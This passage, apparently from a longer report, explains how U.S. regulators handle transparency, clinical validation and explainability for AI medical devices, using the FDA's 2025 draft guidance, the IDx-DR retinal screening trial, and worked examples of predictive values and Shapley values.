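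The three regulators expanded the disclosure principle in their 2024 transparency document, which covers who needs information, what they need and why, and where, when and how to provide it. A hospital administrator choosing a product needs different facts from a nurse responding to its alert, and both may need to know about an update. None of these documents is binding on makers. They also don't specify what a maker should put in each part of a submission, which the FDA addressed in its draft guidance of January 2025.

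### Who sees what under the 2025 draft

In the draft, FDA explains why it wants each kind of information, what the maker should include, and where in the submission to put it, which largely determines who will read it.

| Material | FDA reviewers | Clinicians and other users | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device description | All of it | The parts repeated in labeling | The parts repeated in the public summary |
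| Labeling | All of it | All of it | Only if someone posts it |
| Model description | Enough detail to build an equivalent model | A high-level account of methods and architecture | The class of model and its limitations |
| Development and test data | Full account, including named clinical sites | Sources, sites, sample size and demographics | Sources, size and demographics |
| Risk management file | All of it | Any resulting warnings or instructions | Not normally |
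| Public summary | All of it | All of it | All of it |

Makers should tell all three audiences that the device uses AI and explain how AI serves its intended use. A device may never appear on the FDA's list of AI devices if its public summary omits the fact that it uses AI.

The device description should cover the whole product, including its inputs and outputs, the intended users and their training, and the setting. The maker should also explain how much the device automates compared with current care and how users will act on the output. Reviewers can learn more from seeing the product work, so FDA suggests screen captures, sample reports or a recorded demonstration.

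### Labeling

The draft comes closest to binding law on labeling. Existing regulations require a device to come with adequate directions for use. For a prescription device, those directions must allow a licensed practitioner to use it safely and for its intended purposes. FDA suggests that clear information about the model and its performance "could be" one way to meet this requirement. Every maker must meet it, but may do so in another way.

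The recommended labeling includes the meaning of the output, the degree of automation, the sources and demographics of the development data, and the design and results of the validation study. The maker should report results by patient characteristics, clinical site and equipment, with confidence intervals. If a hospital can choose the threshold at which an alert sounds, the labeling should give the performance at each setting and explain how users can tell which setting is active.

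Some of the smaller recommendations address errors that no explanation of the model's reasoning would reveal. For example, a hospital and a maker may both have a data field called "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records self-reported sex. The model would then receive the wrong input with no visible fault. The draft also covers diagnoses based on little data. If the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, users may benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that form.

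Patients and caregivers count as users if they operate the device, interpret its output or make decisions based on it. The maker should give them material at a suitable reading level or explain to the FDA how they will manage without it.

### What only reviewers see

The most detailed disclosure goes to the FDA alone. A maker should describe its model well enough "to enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". This description includes the model's architecture, features, parameters and training method, and how the maker chose any thresholds. The maker should also name the clinical sites that supplied data, describe how experts labeled the cases, and show that nobody used the test data during development.

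A reviewer can use this material to find a faulty basis for a model's outputs without explaining any single output. FDA gives the example of skin photographs in which every melanoma appears beside a ruler. A model trained on them may learn to detect rulers. If the test photographs have the same flaw, the model's accuracy will look excellent. A reviewer who knows how the maker collected both sets of photographs could notice the problem, but a clinician who sees only the final score could not.

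Even a reviewer who knows every parameter of a large network may not know why it classified a particular scan as abnormal. In an appendix on usability, FDA contrasts deep neural networks with a simple decision tree, which most users can follow. FDA says it may not be feasible to explain a deep neural network so that a user completely understands the basis of its recommendations, "even with comprehensive information on its inputs, nodes, and weights". Users may therefore be unable to verify easily and independently whether an output is appropriate.

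That admission is consistent with the review criterion for decision support, because software that fails the criterion is a device, and the FDA can judge it on other evidence.

### Visualizations and explanation features

In the draft, the FDA does not ask makers to add explanation features. If a device has them, the maker should describe them to reviewers and explain in the labeling any visualization that adds context to the output. The FDA accepts that such tools can increase transparency and users' confidence in the output, but warns that they could "significantly mislead" the intended users if the maker has not designed and validated them well for those users. It therefore advises makers to develop and validate explanation metrics and visualizations "through appropriate testing".

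The draft does not specify what that testing should measure. A maker could test whether a heatmap matches the network's calculation, or whether radiologists make fewer mistakes with the heatmap than without it. The reference to the target user group suggests the second kind of test, but a map could pass it and still poorly reflect how the model works. A maker could also measure only whether users like the map, but that would be weak evidence of either accuracy or usefulness, because users may like a map that makes them more confident in a wrong output.

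The FDA's general case for transparency has the same difficulty. The FDA writes that appropriate transparency information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, and that model cards can increase trust and understanding. It cites no study for either claim. Even if both are correct, willingness and trust don't measure safety, because good disclosure should sometimes persuade a hospital not to buy a product.

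Elsewhere, however, the draft states that telling users about a significant clinical risk, such as poor performance in a subgroup, may not adequately control it. Suppose a cancer detector misses half the tumors in women under 40. A prominent warning would make the device more transparent, but some clinicians would overlook it, and the test would still be poor for these patients. The maker might have to retrain the model or exclude them from the intended use.

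Makers that rely on information to control a risk should show that users can find and apply that information. Separate FDA guidance on human factors calls for formal testing with users where a mistake could cause serious harm. For more complex devices, one option FDA suggests is a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they then did. FDA expects the most difficulty where users have little training, decisions are urgent, the model has no evident biological mechanism, or updates change the model.

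### The model card and a worked example

A model card is a short, structured summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. FDA does not require one, but a maker can put a card in the labeling, the public summary or both. FDA based the order and format of its sample card on research with users, but says the sample is not a template. It recommends that digital cards let readers expand one section at a time, which is not possible in the public summary because it is a static PDF.

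The draft includes a completed card for an invented product. The software uses a ten-second electrocardiogram to screen for "Disease X", defined as a heart wall at least 15 mm thick. The card lists the type of model, a convolutional neural network, and the results of a test on 25,000 patients at five health systems. The software flagged 84 percent of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 83 percent of those without it (its specificity).

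FDA then converts these rates into numbers of patients. It assumes that 20 percent of the intended population has the disease, which is 200 people in every 1,000.

- The software flags 0.84 × 200 = 168 people who have the disease.
- It also flags 0.17 × 800 = 136 people who do not.
- The chance that a flagged person has the disease is therefore 168 / (168 + 136), or about 55 percent.

This kind of disclosure is useful because a clinic can repeat the calculation for its own patients. If only 5 percent of them have the disease, the software will correctly flag 42 people in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 162. The model and its error rates are the same, but the chance that a flagged patient has the disease falls to about 21 percent, a drop that a saliency map would not show.

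The FDA's own example of good disclosure provides a great deal of transparency but almost no explainability. The software can report that the disease is present, that it is unlikely, or that the recording failed a quality check, but neither the card nor the rest of the sample summary indicates which part of the electrocardiogram led to a result.

The sample summary's comparison of the product with its predicate could also mislead readers. It gives the new product's sensitivity as 87 percent and the predicate's as 82, but the 87 percent comes from data the maker used during development. The independent test gave 84 percent, so the real lead may be two points instead of five. The card labels the 87 and 84 percent figures correctly, but a reader who looked only at the comparison would not know the difference between them.

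### What the public summary must contain

Most authorizations produce a public summary, and the law sets its minimum content. A 510(k) summary must be detailed enough to provide "an understanding of the basis for a determination of substantial equivalence". For premarket approval, the FDA must release a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness information behind its order. A De Novo decision summary is meant to give a balanced account of the scientific evidence.

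FDA recommends that the summary of an AI device also cover the class of model, the size and sources of the datasets, and the demographics of the patients in the data and of the population the device is for. Makers should describe the uncertainty of the predictions and any plan for updating the model. They may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A maker using the 510(k) route can instead file a statement promising to supply safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks.

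The maker of a 510(k) device drafts its summary. Most AI devices were cleared through the 510(k) pathway, so the public record is largely the makers' own account, written to show that each device resembles an older product. Makers therefore have little reason to discuss how their models reach an output.

### Where the draft stands

The FDA had not finalized the draft by October 2026, but it has moved the task up its agenda. For fiscal 2026, the agency placed the final version on its B-list. According to FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development*, that list holds guidance the agency's device center intends to publish as resources permit, while the A-list holds the center's priorities. In April 2026 the center's director, Michelle Tarver, said staff were reviewing comments on the draft (MedTech Dive, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports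 that finalizing the draft was among the top priorities the agency published on October 1 for fiscal 2027, which ends on September 30, 2027.

FDA notes that it may not publish every guidance document on its A-list or B-list, because staff often have to turn to product reviews or urgent public health work. It generally aims to resolve 80 percent of draft guidance documents within three years of the close of comments, as resources permit. For this draft, that period would end in April 2028.

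Officials sometimes describe the recommendations more firmly than the text supports. MedTech Dive reported Tarver as saying that all AI algorithms are required to be trained on data reflecting the intended population, but the draft only recommends this. A reviewer could still refuse a device whose data didn't reflect that population, because the maker would struggle to meet the legal standard for its route to market.

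### A binding example: software that reads the retina

Special controls can require disclosure for a particular type of device. The special controls for IDx-DR, the retinal screening software, and its successors are in 21 CFR 886.1100.

The controls divide information between audiences much as the draft does. The maker must give the FDA a full technical characterization of the software, including its algorithms. The labeling must cover:

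- how to obtain good images, and how the user's actions and training affect performance;
- the type of image the device uses and the kind of output it produces;
- warnings about image quality, about screening for conditions outside the approved use, and about the need for follow-up care;
- clinical performance for each output, with confidence intervals, and a description of the patients and setting in which the maker tested the device.

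A maker that omits one of these items has not met the conditions for class II, which is much more serious than omitting something a draft only recommends. But the binding list is shorter than the recommended one. For this device type, the FDA requires test results and warnings, but it does not require a description of the training data in the labeling or reasons for an individual result.

Other device types have their own lists. For example, The Priority Review reports that the controls for the ablation software in the November 2026 order are in 21 CFR 892.2052.

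### What audits find in public summaries

Salih and colleagues measured how much of this information reaches the public. They searched 1,105 FDA summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 by computer for terms such as "explainability", "bias" and "traceability". Seven researchers then read the passages to decide whether each contained real evidence or only a passing mention. They also read summaries in which the search had found nothing, in case makers had used other words.

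The researchers scored each summary on six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international consortium's guidelines for trustworthy medical AI. For explainability, a summary had to describe interpretable outputs or feature-level insights, such as a saliency map or highlighted important regions. They set aside 586 reports and based their percentages on the other 519.

| Principle | Example of evidence that counted | Summaries with evidence (of 519) |
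|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Tests with noise or missing data | 299 (57.6%) |
| Universality | Validation at several institutions | 174 (33.5%) |
| Usability | Usability testing or clinician feedback | 136 (26.2%) |
| Fairness | Results for subgroups of patients | 130 (25.0%) |
| Traceability | Logs or records of data origin | 43 (8.3%) |
| Explainability | Saliency maps or highlighted regions | 18 (3.5%) |

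No summary had evidence for all six principles, and 128 had none. Only five submissions used the word "explainability". The share with evidence of explainability did not exceed 5.5 percent in any year and was zero in 2023. Salih and colleagues found no significant link between a device's clearance year and whether its summary covered at least three principles.

That overall result combines opposite trends. The share of summaries with fairness evidence rose from 12.8 percent in 2021 to 33.5 percent in 2025, while the share with usability evidence fell from 36.2 to 16.2 percent. The fall is a concern if the FDA wants makers to show that users can find and apply information, although makers may have shortened their write-ups rather than tested less.

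The exact percentages depend on a selection step that Salih and colleagues do not fully explain. They say they excluded the 586 summaries because these contained no evidence related to their criteria. If so, the 18 summaries with explainability evidence are 1.6 percent of all those collected, but it is unclear why 128 of the summaries they kept also had no evidence for any principle. Very few summaries discuss explanation, whether or not the excluded ones are counted.

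The count also depends on what qualifies as an explanation. Much radiology software marks a suspected lesion on the image as its main output, and a generous reader might treat that mark as an explanation of an overall positive result. The reviewers probably did not count most such marks, since they gave only 18 positive scores in a field dominated by radiology.

Basic facts about patients are also often missing. Salih and colleagues cite an earlier review of 692 cleared devices in which only 3.6 percent of validation datasets had their racial or ethnic composition reported, and 81.6 percent of reports gave no ages. A hospital could not use those reports to judge whether the test patients resembled its own. This is arguably a worse failure than the lack of saliency maps, because the makers would usually have had at least some of these facts and could have stated them in a line or two.

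### Missing from the summary or missing from the file

An audit of public summaries cannot show what the FDA received. Any of the 501 summaries without explainability evidence could belong to a device with no explanation feature, a device with a heatmap that the maker described in the labeling and tested thoroughly in its confidential submission, or a device with a heatmap that the maker never tested.

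Salih and colleagues acknowledge that a gap may mean a maker either did not follow a principle or did not report following it. The low scores also do not show that makers broke any rules, since FUTURE-AI is not FDA law. Nearly all the summaries describe products designed before the January 2025 draft appeared, so the study is a poor test of whether makers follow that draft.

Some of the gap would remain even if makers followed the draft perfectly. The detailed model description belongs in the confidential software documentation, and the public summary need only include the class of model and its limitations. A reviewer could therefore thoroughly understand the model's design while outsiders did not understand it at all.

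If the FDA has evidence that a device's public summary leaves out, its decision may still be sound, but hospitals and independent researchers cannot check it and must trust that reviewers asked for the right tests. If the FDA never had the evidence, the decision itself is weaker. Only the agency's files could show how often each situation occurs, and the FDA could settle much of the question by publishing counts from those files without revealing any trade secrets.

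### Disclosure through health-record software

A separate federal rule is meant to give clinicians information directly. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology certifies electronic health-record systems. Certification is voluntary, but most vendors seek it because hospitals and physicians need certified systems to meet the terms of some Medicare programs. In December 2023, the office finalized the rule, known as HTI-1, which set conditions for predictive tools in certified systems.

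Since January 2025, vendors of certified software have had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, unsuitable uses, input features, steps taken to make it fair, external validation, and update schedule. Together, the attributes are much like a model card inside the record system. The rule applies whether or not the tool is a device, so it can cover decision support software that the FDA does not oversee.

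The attributes describe the tool as a whole, not its result for one patient. A physician could learn that a sepsis model uses heart rate and white-cell count, but not which of them raised today's score. The rule also sets no minimum level of performance. A vendor can comply by reporting that a tool has had no external validation, and that information is still useful to a hospital deciding whether to switch it on.

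In December 2025 the office proposed removing the source-attribute requirements as part of HTI-5, a broader deregulatory rule. Until a final rule takes effect, vendors must still give users the information required by the current text of 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11). If the requirements are removed, a hospital could still demand the same information in its purchase contract, but a small clinic would have much less power to insist on it.

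## Validated performance: the evidence on which AI devices are authorized

To market a regulated device, the maker usually has to give the FDA evidence that it works, in addition to any disclosures. The agency can refuse authorization if the evidence is too weak. The FDA's 2025 draft says this evidence can come from bench tests, animal studies, clinical performance studies, studies of patient outcomes, or a combination of these. Three study designs matter most for AI that interprets patient data.

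### Standalone tests, reader studies and prospective trials

In a standalone test, the maker runs the finished model on cases not used to develop it and compares each output with a reference standard, the best available account of the patient's true condition, such as a biopsy result or the majority verdict of several experts. The cases are often stored scans, which makes the test retrospective and fairly cheap. A standalone test is most informative for a device that works without a clinician's interpretation, because the model's output is the final result.

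Much imaging software advises a clinician instead, and its accuracy alone can be a poor guide to how well the clinician will perform with it. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers and the software finds 75. The software could still raise the total to 95 if 15 of its 75 are among the 20 the radiologist missed. If the radiologist dismisses ten of those 15, the total will be only 85.

A reader study measures how a device affects clinicians' performance by comparing their interpretations of a set of cases with and without it. According to FDA, reader studies are typically the primary evidence for AI that aids decisions in medical imaging. They measure the combined effect of everything on the screen, so if the software shows both a probability and a saliency map, the maker has to compare versions with and without the map to learn whether the map helped.

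A prospective trial enrolls patients before anyone knows their results and uses the device in its intended setting. It can reveal problems that tests on stored scans miss, such as blurred photographs taken by inexperienced staff. A randomized trial assigns some patients to care with the device and others to care without it, so it can also show whether the device changes patients' outcomes.

### Sensitivity, predictive value and uncertainty

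Sensitivity concerns people known to have a disease and specificity people known not to have it, but a patient who has just received a result needs a different number. The positive predictive value is the chance that a flagged person has the disease, and the negative predictive value is the chance that a cleared person does not. Both depend on how common the disease is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × disease rate) / (sensitivity × disease rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − disease rate))

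The retinal software IDx-DR had a sensitivity of about 87 percent and a specificity of about 90 percent in its main trial, according to the FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*. The table applies those rates to 1,000 people at each of two clinics. The first clinic has roughly the same disease rate as the trial, and the second has an invented rate.

| | 24% have the disease | 10% have the disease |
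|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 209 | 87 |
| Missed | 31 | 13 |
| Wrongly flagged | 76 | 90 |
| Correctly cleared | 684 | 810 |
| Positive predictive value | 209 / 285 = 73% | 87 / 177 = 49% |
| Negative predictive value | 684 / 715 = 96% | 810 / 823 = 98% |

At the second clinic, a positive result is correct only slightly more than half the time, while a negative result is slightly more reliable than at the first. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at both clinics, which may not be true if one clinic's patients have milder disease that is harder to see.

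Every measured rate is also uncertain, because a study includes only a sample of patients. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. IDx-DR flagged 173 of 198 people with the disease, or 87.4 percent, with an interval from 81.9 to 92.9 percent. It flagged 16 of the 19 people whose cross-sectional scan showed swelling at the center of the retina, or 84 percent, but the interval was 62 to 94 percent, so the true rate could be much lower.

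### The draft's advice on validation

FDA gives the opacity of AI models as one reason to test them thoroughly. A model may rely on an irrelevant trait, like the rulers in the melanoma photographs, and if the model is complex, people may be unable to see this by inspecting it. The agency concludes that an evaluation's usefulness depends on the quality, diversity and quantity of the test data.

Its first recommendation is that makers keep test data independent by withholding it from developers and generally taking it from different clinical sites than the development data. FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse U.S. sites may be appropriate, and considers a single site generally inadequate. Makers should also fix the protocol, statistical analysis and success criteria in advance, so that no one can adjust the model or the criteria after seeing the results.

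Makers should report subgroup results because a good average can hide a serious failure. If a device detects cancer in 95 percent of 900 patients who have it but in only 45 percent of another 100, its overall sensitivity is still 90 percent. Under the draft, makers need only try to include a reasonable number of patients from each subgroup, unless they make a specific claim about one. That subgroup should then be large enough for a statistically conclusive result.

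Repeatability is the agreement between repeated measurements under the same conditions. Reproducibility is the agreement when specified conditions change, such as the operator or camera. A study of either shows how stable an output is, but not whether it is correct, since a device can make the same error every time. Such studies are not possible for some devices, for instance because repeated radiation would harm the patient.

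FDA also warns about software that rejects poor-quality images, because some of the rejected images may be good pictures of difficult cases. Suppose two skin-disease apps use the same diagnostic model and receive photographs of the same 100 patients, all of whom have the disease. App A rejects 20 photographs and detects the disease in 76 of the other 80, a sensitivity of 95 percent. App B rejects 5 and detects it in 83 of the other 95, a sensitivity of 87 percent. App A has the higher sensitivity but detects the disease in seven fewer patients. The recommended check is to report the share of rejected images and recalculate the results as if the model had failed on all of them.

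The choice of study should also reflect how much of the decision the clinician makes. For a device that assists a clinician, the important comparison is between the clinician using the device and the clinician working alone or with another device. The manufacturer may need to make this comparison as well as test the device on its own.

### The trial of an autonomous device

The trial of IDx-DR followed much of this advice years before the draft appeared. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care practices between January and July 2017. None had a diagnosis or symptoms of diabetic retinopathy. The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. An outside company locked the software before the trial and kept the results from IDx until the data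 were final.

At each practice, employees who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training. They took two photographs of each eye, and the software returned either a result or a message that better pictures were needed. If three attempts failed, the employees dilated the patient's pupils and tried again. A certified photographer then used a different camera to take wider, stereoscopic photographs and a cross-sectional scan. Three experts at a specialist reading center graded these images without seeing the software's result, and their grading was the reference standard. A patient counted as positive if either eye had more than mild retinopathy or swelling of the central retina.

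Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with high blood sugar to get enough cases. About 32 percent of these recruits had the disease, compared with 19 percent of the other participants. The positive predictive value across the whole trial was 73 percent, but it would be about 67 percent at a disease rate of 19 percent, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 had no usable expert grading and 33 had no usable result from the software, which left 819. The software flagged 173 of the 198 with the disease and gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5 percent. It flagged everyone with more advanced retinopathy, defined as level 43 or higher on the standard severity scale.

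The FDA's summary gives the thresholds as 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity, and Abràmoff and colleagues describe the results as exceeding both. They tested, however, whether the trial could rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent. The lower confidence limit for sensitivity was 81.9 percent, so the trial established a sensitivity above 75 percent with the planned level of confidence, but only the observed value exceeded 85. Specificity exceeded both thresholds even at its lower limit of 86.9 percent. The difference matters because the FDA now writes in its draft that a primary analysis generally should not rest on observed values alone.

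The sensitivity estimate also depends on how missing results are treated. If the experts' grading had contradicted the software's result for all 40 ungraded people, sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent. Ten of the 33 people without a software result had the disease, and counting them as missed would reduce the observed sensitivity to about 83 percent. Under the labeling, clinicians should retest or refer patients without a result, so these ten people did not receive false reassurance.

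IDx tested the software's consistency in a separate study of 24 participants. Three operators used two cameras to photograph each person ten times. Five of the 240 sets of photographs were unusable. The software gave each of 23 people the same result every time, and gave the remaining person one result that differed from the rest, according to Innolitics.

An almost identical version of the software had achieved a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory dataset, about ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons. Newly trained staff took poorer photographs than experts would, and the trial's enrollment method avoided some of the selection bias that inflates laboratory results. The experts who set the reference standard also had better images in the trial than in the laboratory study, so part of the gap reflects a stricter standard. Even so, a hospital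 that relied on the laboratory figure would have overestimated the software's sensitivity in clinics.

### What the FDA required about the software's reasoning

IDx-DR uses separate detectors to identify the characteristic lesions of retinopathy in a photograph, such as small hemorrhages and fatty deposits called exudates. Another trained algorithm then combines their outputs into one diagnosis. Abràmoff and colleagues call this design "physiologically plausible" to some degree, because its separate detectors and final decision step resemble the organization of the human visual cortex.

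The FDA required IDx to describe its algorithms fully and to supply a protocol stating how large a change would require a new submission. In its decision summary, the agency noted that the software could analyze disease features that matter to retina specialists, and that IDx would make future improvements within a "medically relevant framework".

This account described the software's design but did not explain individual diagnoses. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) reported that the user receives one of two results: either the software has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient needs a referral, or the result is negative and the patient should return in 12 months. Neither result includes information about which lesions led to it.

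The FDA's table of risks shows that the authorization depended little on explanation. It lists clinical testing, software verification, hazard analysis and the protocol for changes as protections against false results, and adds labeling as a further protection against missed disease. The agency also reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings would give more chances to find a missed case.

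Knowing the design was still useful. The software wrongly flagged fewer people over 65 than younger people. Abràmoff and colleagues think this is probably because younger people often have a shiny membrane over the retina, which the software can mistake for exudates. That hypothesis would be harder to form about a network without a separate exudate detector. The researchers also expected the design to reduce racial bias, because the lesions look the same in people of every race. The trial found no significant differences by race, but only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, too few to test the claim for that group.

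The special controls do not require later products of this type to use lesion detectors, so another maker could use a single opaque network if its product met the controls.

### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing in people. According to Innolitics, when IDx later sought clearance for a modified IDx-DR, its summary stated that the changes did not affect clinical performance and referred to the original trial. If that statement is correct, repeating a 900-person trial would have added little.

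Showing that a device is equivalent to an existing one does not always remove the need for a trial. According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record, the agency cleared AEYE-DS, a competitor to IDx-DR, as substantially equivalent in November 2022, under the device type first created for IDx-DR. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), since published by the device's developers, reports results from three prospective studies of more than 1,200 patients. The special controls for this device type require every maker to provide clinical performance data. For device types without this requirement, a maker may be able to rely on bench tests or stored cases.

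Lunde and colleagues warn that gaps in evidence can pass along a chain of predicates when the earlier devices also lack rigorous validation. If reviewers accepted a product two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, and this happened three times, each product would resemble the one before it, but the last would be six points less sensitive than the first. The FDA has no such fixed allowance, and a reviewer might notice the decline, but a comparison with the latest predicate alone would not reveal it. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for analyzing plaque in heart arteries, points out that clearance also does not establish that two current products would agree about the same patient.

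### Devices without published clinical validation

Researchers' counts of AI devices that lack clinical evidence differ widely. According to MedTech Dive, a 2024 analysis in *Nature Medicine* by a University of North Carolina team showed that more than 40 percent of authorized AI tools lacked such evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer count, based on the FDA's web pages and summary documents. Lunde and colleagues searched for registered trials instead.

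| Analysis | Devices | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature Medicine*, 2024 | 521, authorized 1995–2022 | Clinical validation data | 226 (43%) had none |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, listed by August 2024 | A clinical performance study | 218 (24%) stated that there was none; 180 (20%) did not say |
| Lunde and colleagues | 1,357, authorized by December 5, 2025 | A linked, registered clinical trial | 1,323 (97.5%) had none |

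The first two results are closer than they look, because the devices with no study and those with no clear statement together make up 44 percent of Windecker and colleagues' sample. But only 24 percent of the documents explicitly stated that no clinical study had been done, so the sample does not show that 44 percent of devices had never undergone one.

The much higher figure from Lunde and colleagues reflects a narrower search, which relied largely on trial registration numbers in the FDA's 510(k) summaries and could miss a trial described without its number. Tests on stored scans, which radiology makers rely on heavily, often have no registration, and only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices had a linked trial. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many devices lack any validation, but it shows that the public can rarely trace a device to a registered trial. Of the 34 trials they found,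 only three had a primary outcome that directly mattered to patients, such as death or serious illness. Most measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect result.

None of these counts shows that a device went untested. A program that sharpens images might need only bench tests, and the FDA may hold studies that the public summary omits. But among the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, Windecker and colleagues found that sensitivity was stated for 183 and specificity for 176. A hospital considering a purchase could therefore repeat the predictive-value calculation for about a third of them at most. The study design was retrospective for 193 devices, prospective without randomization for 41, randomized for 12, and unspecified in the documents for the other 259.

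Devices with no reported validation may also be more likely to be recalled. Lee and colleagues found this association among 950 devices, which they classified by whether their summaries reported no validation, a retrospective test or a prospective trial. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a less certain link between evidence and recalls in the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied.

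### Other sites, rare groups and new equipment

Even a well-designed trial doesn't establish that a device will work everywhere. IDx-DR passed its trial at ten primary care practices, but other practices may have different patients or procedures. These differences can be greater when the trial data come from abroad. FDA may want a larger share of U.S. data for an AI device than for a traditional one, partly because an opaque model may be more sensitive to peculiarities in the data.

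The trial may contain almost no evidence about groups with few participants. If a quarter of the 12 Asian participants had retinopathy, the measured sensitivity for that group would depend on three people. A finding of "no significant difference" may simply mean that the study was too small to detect one. The trial also excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, so its results do not apply to them.

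Another limit is that IDx designed the software to detect only diabetic retinopathy, and IDx warns in the labeling that it does not screen for glaucoma. Six participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, but received a negative result. The researchers estimated that about two of them had some form of glaucoma. Given the software's purpose, these results were not errors, but a patient could easily take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy.

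A change in equipment can undermine a validation result even when the patients and the disease stay the same. The FDA authorized IDx-DR in 2018 for use with one camera, the Topcon NW400. A later version, LumineticsGo, uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the maker ran a new prospective trial at eight primary care practices in 2023. Knowing that the software detects hemorrhages would not have been enough to predict how many it would still find in the new images.

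## Fidelity: whether an explanation shows what the model did

A trial can measure how often software is right without showing which parts of its input led to its results. Researchers try to identify those parts with post hoc explanations, mainly saliency maps for images and Shapley values for data with named variables such as age or blood pressure. These explanations are evidence about a model only if they have fidelity, meaning that they show what the model did.

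### How a gradient-based saliency map works

The simple saliency map described earlier colors the pixels whose brightness most affects the output. Software measures these effects by running the image through the network and then working backward from the score for one finding. The set of effects, one per pixel, is called the gradient.

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, so its gradient is the list of weights, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A deep network's gradient, however, describes only the effect of tiny changes to the image at hand. Suppose the score rises as a shadow darkens but levels off once the shadow is fairly dark. If a patient's shadow is very dark, a slight change barely affects the score, so the gradient is close to zero at the spot that led to the diagnosis.

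Researchers later developed other methods to try to fix this. Integrated gradients fades the image in from a blank one and adds up the gradients along the way. Grad-CAM, which is common in medical imaging, takes gradients at one of the network's last layers, where each value summarizes a patch of the image, so its map colors broad regions instead of single pixels. Because these methods measure different things, their maps of the same prediction can disagree even if both programs work correctly.

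### Shapley values, worked by hand

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP applies them to a model by treating the inputs as players and the prediction as the payout. For input *i*:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the average prediction when the inputs in S have this patient's values and the others vary as they do in a reference group. In other words, the software reveals the patient's inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the prediction changes when it reveals input *i*.

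Take an invented score that predicts the risk of deterioration from low blood pressure (L) and confusion (C), each 1 if present and 0 if absent:

Risk in percent = 4 + 4L + 8C + 24LC

The last term is an interaction because it adds 24 percentage points only when both signs are present. The risk is 4 percent with neither sign, 8 percent with low blood pressure alone, 12 percent with confusion alone and 40 percent with both. If the reference group has equal numbers of these four kinds of patient, the average prediction is 16 percent.

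A patient with both signs has a predicted risk of 40 percent. Revealing only the low blood pressure gives an average of (8 + 40) / 2 = 24 percent, and revealing only the confusion gives (12 + 40) / 2 = 26 percent.

| Input | Change if revealed first | Change if revealed second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 24 − 16 = 8 | 40 − 26 = 14 | 11 |
| Confusion | 26 − 16 = 10 | 40 − 24 = 16 | 13 |

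The two values add up to 24, the difference between this patient's prediction and the average. A clinician can correctly conclude from them that both signs raised the prediction and that confusion raised it slightly more.

They don't show the interaction. A nurse who sees "+11" beside low blood pressure might expect the predicted risk to fall by 11 points if the blood pressure returned to normal. It would actually fall by 28 points, from 40 to 12 percent. That drop is a change in the model's output, and it can't be used to determine whether treating the blood pressure would help the patient.

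The values also depend on the reference group. If it contains only patients with neither sign, the Shapley values for the same prediction are 16 for low blood pressure and 20 for confusion. A different score with no interaction, 4 + 16L + 20C, would give this patient the same risk and the same two values. However, it would predict a 20 percent risk for a patient with low blood pressure alone, compared with 8 percent under the first score. The Shapley calculation is exact in both cases, but a clinician who sees only its results cannot tell which score produced them.

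With more inputs, exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Twenty inputs can form more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the values, which adds another source of error.

### Randomization checks

If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back toward the input, and compared the maps at each stage. Second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks until they fit more than 95 percent of the shuffled examples. A network trained this way has memorized its training set and can only guess on new images.

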